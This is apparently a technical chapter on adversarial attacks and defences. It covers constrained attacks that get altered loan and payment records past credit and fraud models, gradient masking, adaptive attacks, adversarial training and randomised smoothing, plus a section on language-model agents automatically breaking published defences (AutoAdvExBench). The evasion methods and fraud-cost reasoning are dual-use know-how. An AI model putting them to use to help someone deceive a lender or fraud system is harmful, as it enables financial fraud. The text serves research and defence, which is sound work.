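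Relations are harder to enforce, because a change that satisfies one can break another. The attack therefore turns each relation into a penalty, which is zero if the record satisfies the relation and otherwise measures how far the record is from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 both hold | penalty 1 + penalty 2 |
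| Rule 1 or rule 2 holds | the smaller of the two penalties |

In one of the datasets they use, a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, and open accounts must not outnumber total accounts. Together these give

penalty = min( |term − 36|, |term − 60| ) + max( 0, open accounts − total accounts ).

A record with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 + 2, or 6. The attacker then searches for the perturbation that maximizes

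L(x + δ, y) − (sum of all penalties).

A gradient search seldom makes two quantities exactly equal, so the attack also repairs the record after each step. The monthly instalment on a loan, for example, follows from the amount P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ( (1 + r)ᵗ − 1 ).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to 9,000, the repair step changes the instalment to 298.93.

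### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

The simplest attack of this kind, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), is PGD with the penalties and the repair step added. Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) uses Auto-PGD's rule of halving the step size when progress stalls, and it carries part of each move into the next. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The random start helps when every small change to the original breaks a rule.

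MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack) needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it can attack decision trees as well as neural networks. It keeps a population of altered records, mixes and mutates them, and selects those that do well on the probability of the wrong class, the total penalty and the distance from the original. But it needs many queries. With the settings in the 2023 paper, it creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations, so one application takes 10,000 queries.

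The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record and then MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same combination to test a newer type of model for tabular data. The 2023 version of CAA also runs CPGD first, and against one credit model it took about a tenth of the time MOEVA needed alone.

### Results on LendingClub loans

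Much of this research uses LCLD, a dataset of about 1.3 million loans from the US lending platform LendingClub, 20% of which defaulted. Simonetto and colleagues started from bad loans that the model had correctly rejected, and counted an attack as successful only if the altered record obeyed all the rules and the model accepted it. The table shows accuracy on the bad loans for three neural networks designed for tabular data, with changes limited to an L2 distance of 0.5. MOEVA uses only the network's output probabilities, while CAA also uses its gradients.

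| Network | Training | No attack | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | Ordinary | 68.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| TabTransformer | Ordinary | 70.6% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| VIME | Ordinary | 66.6% | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| RLN | Adversarial | 70.7% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 74.5% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| VIME | Adversarial | 65.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% |

Access to the gradients made a large difference only for VIME. An attacker with query access did almost as well against the other two networks. But 10,000 queries are realistic only for someone who can call the model from a program. An applicant who gets one decision per application can't apply 10,000 times, and the lender doesn't normally tell her the predicted probability.

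Adversarial training protected two of the networks almost completely and the third hardly at all. The researchers generated the training examples without enforcing the rules, which takes less computation.

They also defined attackers with less access, who have to train a surrogate model on the target's own training data, a tenth of it, or separate data from a similar source, such as another bank's public loan records. In these transfer attacks, the adversarially trained TabTransformer was the hardest target and VIME the easiest.

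The results depend heavily on details of the attack. In the 2023 version, CPGD reduced RLN's accuracy to 1.9%, while CAPGD reduced it only to 26.5%. In the 2024 version, CAPGD reduced it to 0.2% but CPGD had no effect, so a lender who tested the network only with that version of CPGD would have concluded that it was robust.

The 2024 version also tested LowProFool, an attack that Ballet and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. LowProFool mostly changes fields that look unimportant, so that a bank employee is less likely to notice the changes. Ballet and colleagues reported a high success rate, but LowProFool does not account for relations between fields, and on LCLD it never lowered a network's accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

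One network, STG, resisted every attack on LCLD fairly well. It learns during training which fields to use. According to the appendix of *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, its accuracy on bad loans fell from 66.4% to 53.6% under CAA, and running CAPGD for ten times as many steps made no difference.

All of these figures assume that the altered loan would still have gone bad. That is doubtful whenever the attack reduces the amount or changes the term, because both affect whether the borrower can repay.

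### What an attacker gains by knowing the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether an attack takes the rules into account. They attacked the same neural network in three ways, changing each field by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. The table shows the average number of valid records that changed the network's prediction. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments.

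| Method | LCLD | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforce the main rule at each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Also freeze fields the attacker can't change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A researcher who used only the first method would find almost no valid attacks on LCLD and might conclude that the network was safe. But an attacker who followed the rules could produce over 2,800 valid attacks, about a tenth of the number of loans in the test set. The main rule for LCLD was the instalment formula. For the two payment datasets, the main rule was that each categorical field must hold exactly one category, so a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

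Freezing fields made the attack on LCLD more successful by stopping it from breaking other rules. It caused hardly any additional errors. Only 73.2% of the records that fooled the network under the second method were valid, so about 2,829 records must have fooled it in total, almost the same number as under the third method.

On IEEE-CIS, freezing the fields that a fraudster can't control removed nearly all the successful attacks. The network relied mostly on those fields, which include the payment company's internal risk features. A bank can therefore make evasion harder by using fields that customers can't edit, though its model may lose accuracy if the editable fields are informative.

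These counts include errors in both directions, so a good loan that the network now rejects is treated as a successful attack. They therefore overstate what an applicant could gain, as the German example does.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how well the network ranked bad loans above good ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On LCLD, a random ranking would score about 0.20 and a perfect one would score 1. The network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under the third method, which is worse than random. With adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under the same attack. Cutting off values more than three standard deviations from the average didn't help, probably because changes of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely push values that far.

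Many lenders and payment companies use gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine the outputs of many small trees. Zeng and colleagues attacked one such model, XGBoost, with Square Attack. On LCLD, the attack changed 290 predictions, compared with 2,797 for the neural network. The lower count doesn't mean XGBoost was robust, because its ranking score still fell to 0.179. They also tested only a version of Square Attack that didn't enforce the rules.

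### Tests on systems that banks use

Ghamizi and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, worked with a major bank that used a model to decide on overdraft requests. Standard attacks produced many altered requests that fooled the model, but all of them broke a rule and couldn't have occurred in practice. The team then wrote a search method, a forerunner of MOEVA, that found thousands of valid requests that fooled the model, while also trying to make the overdraft as large as possible. Adversarial training on these examples made the model resist the attack.

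The bank's employees ran this test with the researchers, so it doesn't show that a customer could have done the same. Banks compute many of a model's inputs from the customer's answers and other records. *TabularBench* (2024) describes this processing as secret and inaccessible to an attacker. A customer who changes one answer can't be sure which inputs will change.

Employees may also check a suspicious application by hand. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people notice a change in a table row more easily than one in an image. Each field has a meaning, so an age of 120 stands out, as does an age that doesn't match the age group listed next to it.

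Cartella and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three query attacks, ZOO, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, to financial data. Their distance measure discourages changes to the fields that a person would check. They first tested the attacks on the German Credit dataset, trying to get rejected applications accepted without changing credit history, marital status and sex, guarantors or age. All three attacks succeeded every time without producing unrealistic values. The distance measure cut the number of changes to human-checked fields by 64% for Boundary Attack, but by only 16% for the other two.

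They then sent altered fraudulent records to a production fraud-detection system, which accepted 13.6% of them. This was a transfer attack, which probably explains much of the drop from 100%. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same records the system would have accepted unaltered. Still, a success rate of about one in seven may be enough for a fraudster who can make many attempts.

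### The cost of evading a payment check

A payment fraudster can try again with another card, but each attempt costs money. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev et al., 2022) replaces the usual perturbation budget with an estimate of what each change would cost the attacker. In its experiments on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 600,000 payments, the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type.

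Suppose a new email address costs a fraudster $1 and a stolen card of a different type costs $20. If she needs both to get a payment accepted, she loses $6 on a $15 purchase and gains $479 on a $500 one. A model that is easy to fool on small payments may therefore lose the bank little money, while a few weak points on large payments can lose it a lot. An L∞ or L2 budget doesn't capture this difference because it limits only the size of the changes to the input, regardless of their price or the value of the payment.

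Kireev and colleagues found that attacks of this kind could be profitable and that their defences reduced the damage. Defending a fraud model can make it perform worse when there is no attack. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) kept this drop in performance below 7% in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*.

### A worked example: three ways to get a loan

An invented lender estimates the risk of default from two quantities, the size of the loan relative to yearly income and the number of recent credit enquiries. A credit enquiry is the entry that appears on someone's credit file when she applies for a loan. The model is

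log-odds of default = −2.2 + 4 · (loan / income) + 0.3 · (recent enquiries).

A probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), so a log-odds of z corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%.

An applicant earns 40,000 a year, wants to borrow 10,000 and has two recent enquiries. Her log-odds are −2.2 + 1 + 0.6 = −0.6, which gives a risk of 35%, so the lender refuses. She could get the loan in three ways.

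| What she does | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Her real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an income of 80,000 | −1.1 | Just under 25% | Unchanged |
| Borrows 5,000 instead | −1.1 | Just under 25% | A smaller debt to repay |
| Waits until both enquiries lapse | −1.2 | 23% | Unchanged |

If a loan model approves an applicant only after she reports double her real income, she has committed fraud. Her altered record is also an adversarial example, because the model now accepts a loan whose real risk hasn't changed. Asking for a payslip might stop her, but making the model less sensitive to small changes wouldn't, because doubling the figure far exceeds any small perturbation budget.

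An applicant who really borrows less produces the same inputs as one who lies, a ratio of 0.125 and two enquiries, so the model gives both the same score. Only the honest applicant deserves the lower score. Judging an attack on a credit model therefore requires knowing what happened outside the record, and results on LCLD that allow changes to the loan amount are difficult to interpret for the same reason.

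If a loan applicant waits until her recent credit enquiries no longer count, every entry on her form is true and she has broken no rule, but her ability to repay hasn't improved. Enquiries help predict default without causing it, because people who apply for several loans at once are often short of money. Someone who can wait may be in slightly less financial trouble than someone who can't, so the lower risk score might be partly justified.

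### When applicants respond to the rule

Once many applicants know that enquiries count against them, more of them will wait, and the number of enquiries will predict default less well. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treated this as a game in two moves. The lender announces a rule f, which equals 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with true features x then presents the features x′ that maximize

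(value of approval) · f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of getting from x to x′. If approval is worth 600 to the applicant in the example and waiting costs her 200, she waits. If it costs her 700, she doesn't.

The lender should therefore choose a rule that will still work after applicants respond to it. If every applicant can easily clear her enquiries, the lender gains little by counting them and should rely more on fields that are hard to change. The lender can also set a stricter threshold, assuming that everyone will improve her score a little. This hurts honest applicants who would have qualified under the old threshold, because they must now go to the same trouble to be accepted.

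An ordinary evasion attack involves one attacker and a fixed model, whereas strategic classification deals with a population of people who find it easier or harder to change their inputs. Most of them have no access to the model's parameters and no wish to do harm. Hardt and colleagues assumed that changing x doesn't change the true class, so their basic model doesn't cover applicants who become more likely to repay by borrowing less.

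To apply the theory, a lender needs to know how hard it is for applicants to change each behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) estimated this in a field experiment in Kenya, where some lenders judge customers by how they use their phones. The researchers recorded participants' phone use through an app and offered them money for behaviour that a given rule rewarded. Their responses showed which habits people change easily. A rule that accounted for this performed better than a standard one when participants knew how the rule worked. The experiment didn't issue real loans, so it didn't measure defaults.

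### Where lenders lose money

Lenders have lost a lot of money to false documents and identities, but there seems to be no public record of a loss caused by an application that someone optimised to fool a credit model. This is only weak evidence that such losses don't happen, because a bank may never find out why its model approved a bad loan and has little reason to publish the explanation if it does.

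Simpler fraud causes large losses. In 2023 the inspector general of the US Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans and grants had gone to potential fraudsters, while the agency put the figure at $36 billion. Fraudsters invented businesses, inflated payrolls and used stolen identities. The government had relaxed its checks to pay quickly, so these losses are weak evidence of how well an ordinary lender's model works, but they show what people try first when money is available.

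Zeng and colleagues cite worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024. That total covers fraud by any method, including purchases with stolen card details that no model flagged, so it doesn't show how much involved deliberate evasion. A fraudster might buy from a shop in the victim's city to make the payment look normal, but as with phishing pages, the records wouldn't show whether she had guessed that this would work or calculated it.

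### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The listing excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so handling money doesn't by itself make a payment-fraud model subject to these requirements. This is a little surprising, since fraudsters have more reason than most borrowers to attack a model.

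Lenders don't have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed the duties for credit scoring through an amending law that The National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 15 doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or prescribe a test. A lender who discarded invalid records after the attack could report almost no successful attacks on a model like the one in *FraudBench*, so the choice of test may matter more than the wording of the duty.

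US law gives applicants information that can help them change a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses a loan must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statute itself imposes this duty, so a new administration can't remove it by withdrawing regulators' guidance. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the main factors that lowered it. The lender must list up to four, plus the number of enquiries if that was a key factor.

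The same calculation can serve as an attack or as advice. *PermuteAttack* (2020) searches for the fewest changes that reverse a credit model's decision, and on the German Credit dataset it had to change an average of 2.35 fields. For one customer predicted to default, the suggested changes included saving more, having her salary paid into an account at the bank and finding a guarantor. She could do all three honestly, and the savings and the guarantor would give the lender real protection.

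A US refusal notice is less precise. The applicant in the worked example would learn that her loan was too large for her income and that she had too many recent enquiries. In FGSM terms, she would learn the sign of the slope for the most important fields but not its size, because the lender doesn't have to explain how much each factor counted. She might reasonably reapply for a loan of 8,000, but her predicted risk would fall only to 31%, and the lender would refuse her again.

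## Which defences work, and how is that tested?

Two kinds of defence have held up in tests. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, and randomised smoothing gives a proof that small enough changes can't alter a prediction. Both protect only against changes up to a stated size, and both reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Most other published defences failed against attacks designed for them. Often the defence had blocked only the attacks its inventors used for testing, and altered inputs that fooled the classifier still existed.

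### Gradient masking

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the network receives it. Values of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all become 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, which stops PGD because it has no direction to follow. But an attacker who raises a value from 0.52 to 0.56 changes the network's input from 0.5 to 0.6, so the defence has turned a change of 0.04 into a change of 0.1.

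In gradient masking, an attack fails because the gradients are useless, but adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking and how to get around each.

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains a step that isn't smooth, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong. The attacker computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step, as the straight-through estimator does for JPEG compression.
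- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many draws, as in expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged. She can then search over z without sending the gradient through the defence.

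The researchers tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, and seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the original papers' limits on how much an input could be changed. The table shows how often each defended model was still correct under attack.

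| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detector based on the local dimension of the data | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Image transformations, such as compression | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random removal of values inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Cleaning with an image generator (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
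| Cleaning with an image generator (Defense-GAN) | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from another network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The last two defences didn't mask gradients. The 55% for Defense-GAN overstates its protection, because the principle behind it gives none in theory, and only imperfections in the generator hindered the attack.

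### Signs of a bad evaluation

A reader can often spot gradient masking in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A single gradient step does better than many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
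- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, the attack that should be stronger does worse, so it must have got stuck. The CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues shows the second sign, because Square Attack did better against it than any of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Each layer of that network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions shift abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to how they will shift.

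A paper that shows none of these signs may still have the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers who treat the list of signs as a complete test, especially for defences that add random noise to a network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic check that detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With 12 cases, the true detection rate could be from 64% to nearly 100%.

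### Adaptive attacks

A standard attack can fail for several reasons, including masking, so a proper test needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all, although almost all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Most of the defences added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen teams of inventors replied, and all twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

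The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' inventors had often tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others used attacks that didn't account for part of the defence, or stopped the search after too few steps.

A subtler mistake is to maximize a loss that doesn't measure whether the attack succeeds. For example, an attacker might have to fool a classifier and get past a detector. She gives each altered image one score for the classifier and one for the detector, and succeeds only if both are positive.

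| Altered image | Classifier score | Detector score | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker must fool a classifier and also evade a detector, and she scores each altered image on both. If she maximizes the sum of the two scores, she can end up choosing an image that the detector catches. The attack then fails even if her search is perfect, and the defence looks robust. If she maximizes the smaller score instead, she can find an image that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in many evaluations.

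Some inventors now report the weakness of standard tests on their own defences. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces a network's final step with one that compares the features the network extracts from an image with typical features for each class. The typical features are partly recalculated from the network's own predictions for the current batch of images, so a tiny change to an image can change them abruptly. Wang says that a standard test would therefore overstate the defence's robustness, and instead attacks several smoother stand-ins for it. This is better practice than most of the thirteen papers followed. However, the same person designed the defence and the test, and the thirteen cases show why someone else should also try to break it.

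### Language-model agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which two members of that team co-wrote, measures how far language models can automate them. It contains 75 defences for image classifiers, of which 51 are real research code from 46 papers and 24 are tidy versions written for a self-study course.

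An agent, here a language model that can read files and run code, receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within the budget. The researchers count a defence as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

The agent first gets the model to run, then makes it differentiable so that gradients exist, tries a single FGSM step, and extends this to PGD. The most successful model in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run, made 22 differentiable, completed a useful FGSM step on 13 and broke 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take gradient steps but never worked out why they failed, a mistake human researchers had also made for years.

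The newest results come from the conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Agent | Real defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The exercises use the same ideas as published defences, so the gap between the columns comes mainly from the state of the code. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. Even in March, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, anyone who publishes a defence could run such an agent on it first. But a failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the defence works, because the agents miss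 most of the defences in the benchmark.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after an attacker has done her worst to every image:

minimize over θ:  E[ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

Suppose one setting of the parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3.0 under the worst perturbation, and another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training selects the first setting, but adversarial training selects the second because it minimises the loss under the worst perturbation.

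Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ten moves of 2 brightness steps each, within a limit of 8.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.
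4. Repeat with the next batch. The attack has to start afresh each time, because the parameters have changed.

Many researchers use a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for how much the attack changes the network's output. A larger weight on the penalty favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

The attack in step 2 has to be good at finding adversarial examples, because the network doesn't learn to resist the ones it misses. Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were said to give extra protection when combined with adversarial training. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the added defence had weakened the attack used for training.

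### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench is a leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack isn't adaptive, the organizers restrict the kinds of defence that may enter and also accept results from stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 table from late 2020 shows that published claims could be far from the truth. One network from a 2020 conference paper classified 93.79% of ordinary images correctly but only 0.26% of attacked ones, hardly better than an undefended network's 0%.

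At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 66% in late 2020 and 71% in 2023. In April 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The highest figure in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, in *VanillaBench*, is 75.28%, for a network with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best networks reach roughly 60%, and the 30 networks Bunzel counts average 46.7%.

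The top-ranked defence on CIFAR-10 uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. At many points inside the network, the method replaces values close to their average with the average itself. If a value averages 2 and the cut-off is 0.1, then 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2, while 2.3 is unchanged. If a perturbation moves a value only within this range, the change has no effect on later layers. The gradient is also zero in this range, so gradient masking is a concern. The defence leads Bartoldson and colleagues by only about one percentage point.

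Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. In the version the researchers used, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

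With perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as the researchers' best network needed. They estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. A forecast so far beyond the data could easily be wrong by a large factor, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

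People wouldn't score above 90% either, according to the same study. Volunteers in a small test looked at images that had fooled the best network, and often they no longer saw the original class. The researchers estimate that this happens to about 10% of attacked images. When the attack targets a robust network, 8 brightness steps on a 32 × 32 picture are apparently enough to make some horses look like something else. The network's "wrong" answer may be reasonable for those images, so 100% accuracy shouldn't be the target for changes of this size.

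### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Large networks and training sets add to the computing required. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million artificial images, compared with the 50,000 real training images in the dataset.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is harder to see, because papers seldom report how accurate an undefended network would have been. Bunzel calculated this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench. The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, compared with the best undefended network for the dataset and with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

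| Dataset and budget | Networks | Robust accuracy | Shortfall against the best | Shortfall against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary networks also have better designs. Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for every ImageNet network, but many of the matches for the other datasets are approximate. The averages include networks dating back to 2018, and newer ones lose less accuracy.

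Some loss is to be expected if networks rely on fragile features, since a network that ignores them gives up useful information.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Take the CIFAR-10 leader, with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.28% on attacked ones. The best ordinary network scores 99.5% and, if it is like other undefended networks, close to zero under attack. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the two are equally accurate when

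99.5 · (1 − q) = 93.6 · (1 − q) + 75.28 · q,

which gives q ≈ 7%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. Compared with the 94.78% network that RobustBench lists as its undefended example, the break-even share is only 1.5%, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A company that loses far more from one successful attack than from one ordinary error should accept the trade much sooner.

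Protection weakens quickly outside the budget used in training. Doubling the budget nearly halved the robust accuracy of the ImageNet network tested at different image sizes. Changing the norm also weakens protection. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on L∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures, and *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten CIFAR-10 networks. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a high leaderboard rank is little evidence of how well a network would classify such a sign.

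### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack and adaptive attacks can show that a network is weak, but they can't show that no better attack exists. Certified robustness requires a proof. The method that scales best to large images is randomised smoothing, which can use any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
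2. Classify each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.

The proof works because, when an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r but still largely overlaps the old cloud. The attack does the most damage when the decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction of the move. Even then, the winning class keeps a vote share of at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ), which is above one half, so the class still wins, as long as r is less than R.

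If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the attacker changes the image by 0.3, the vote share is still at least 75%. At 0.64 it could fall to 50%, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

A radius of 0.64 is small in terms of pixels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows a change of 0.4 brightness steps per value, which is less than an image file can record. On a CIFAR-10 image it allows about 3 steps per value. An attacker could change a single colour value by 163 steps by concentrating the whole change there, but turning a black pixel white takes a length of 1.73. The usual L∞ limit of 8/255 permits perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Certifying against all of those at σ = 0.5 would require a vote share above 99.97%.

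More noise increases the radius only if the vote share doesn't fall too far. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each value by about half the range from black to white, which makes the object harder to recognize. If doubling σ to 1 lowers the vote share from 90% to 70%, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52. Developers therefore usually train these classifiers on noisy images.

The vote share is an estimate. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies vote for "dog", the defender can be 99.9% sure only that the true share is above about 87%, which lowers the certified radius to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the certified radius is no more than 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises that limit to 1.9, but the network has to run 100,000 times for one image.

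Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. For ImageNet and an L2 budget of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. These figures aren't comparable with the roughly 60% on the leaderboard, which allows L∞ changes of 4/255. Such a change can have an L2 length of 6.1 on an ImageNet image, twelve times the certified budget.

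A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed against certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes, such as shifts in colour or shading, that are larger than the certified radius but still hard for a person to notice. The altered image ends up deep inside the wrong class, where the votes are nearly unanimous, so the defence gives the wrong answer and certifies it. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that images within the certified radius of the altered one would get the same answer.

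### Cleaning the input

Other defences try to remove the perturbation before classification. JPEG compression is the simplest of these, and it fails against an attacker who plans for it. Five of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested changed the input before classifying it, and of those five, only Defense-GAN kept more than 9% accuracy.

A more powerful version, diffusion purification, uses a diffusion model, which is an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. The defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then turns the noisy image back into a clean one. The 2022 paper "Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" introduced DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind. It reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comparable to the best adversarial training at the time, without training the classifier on attacks.

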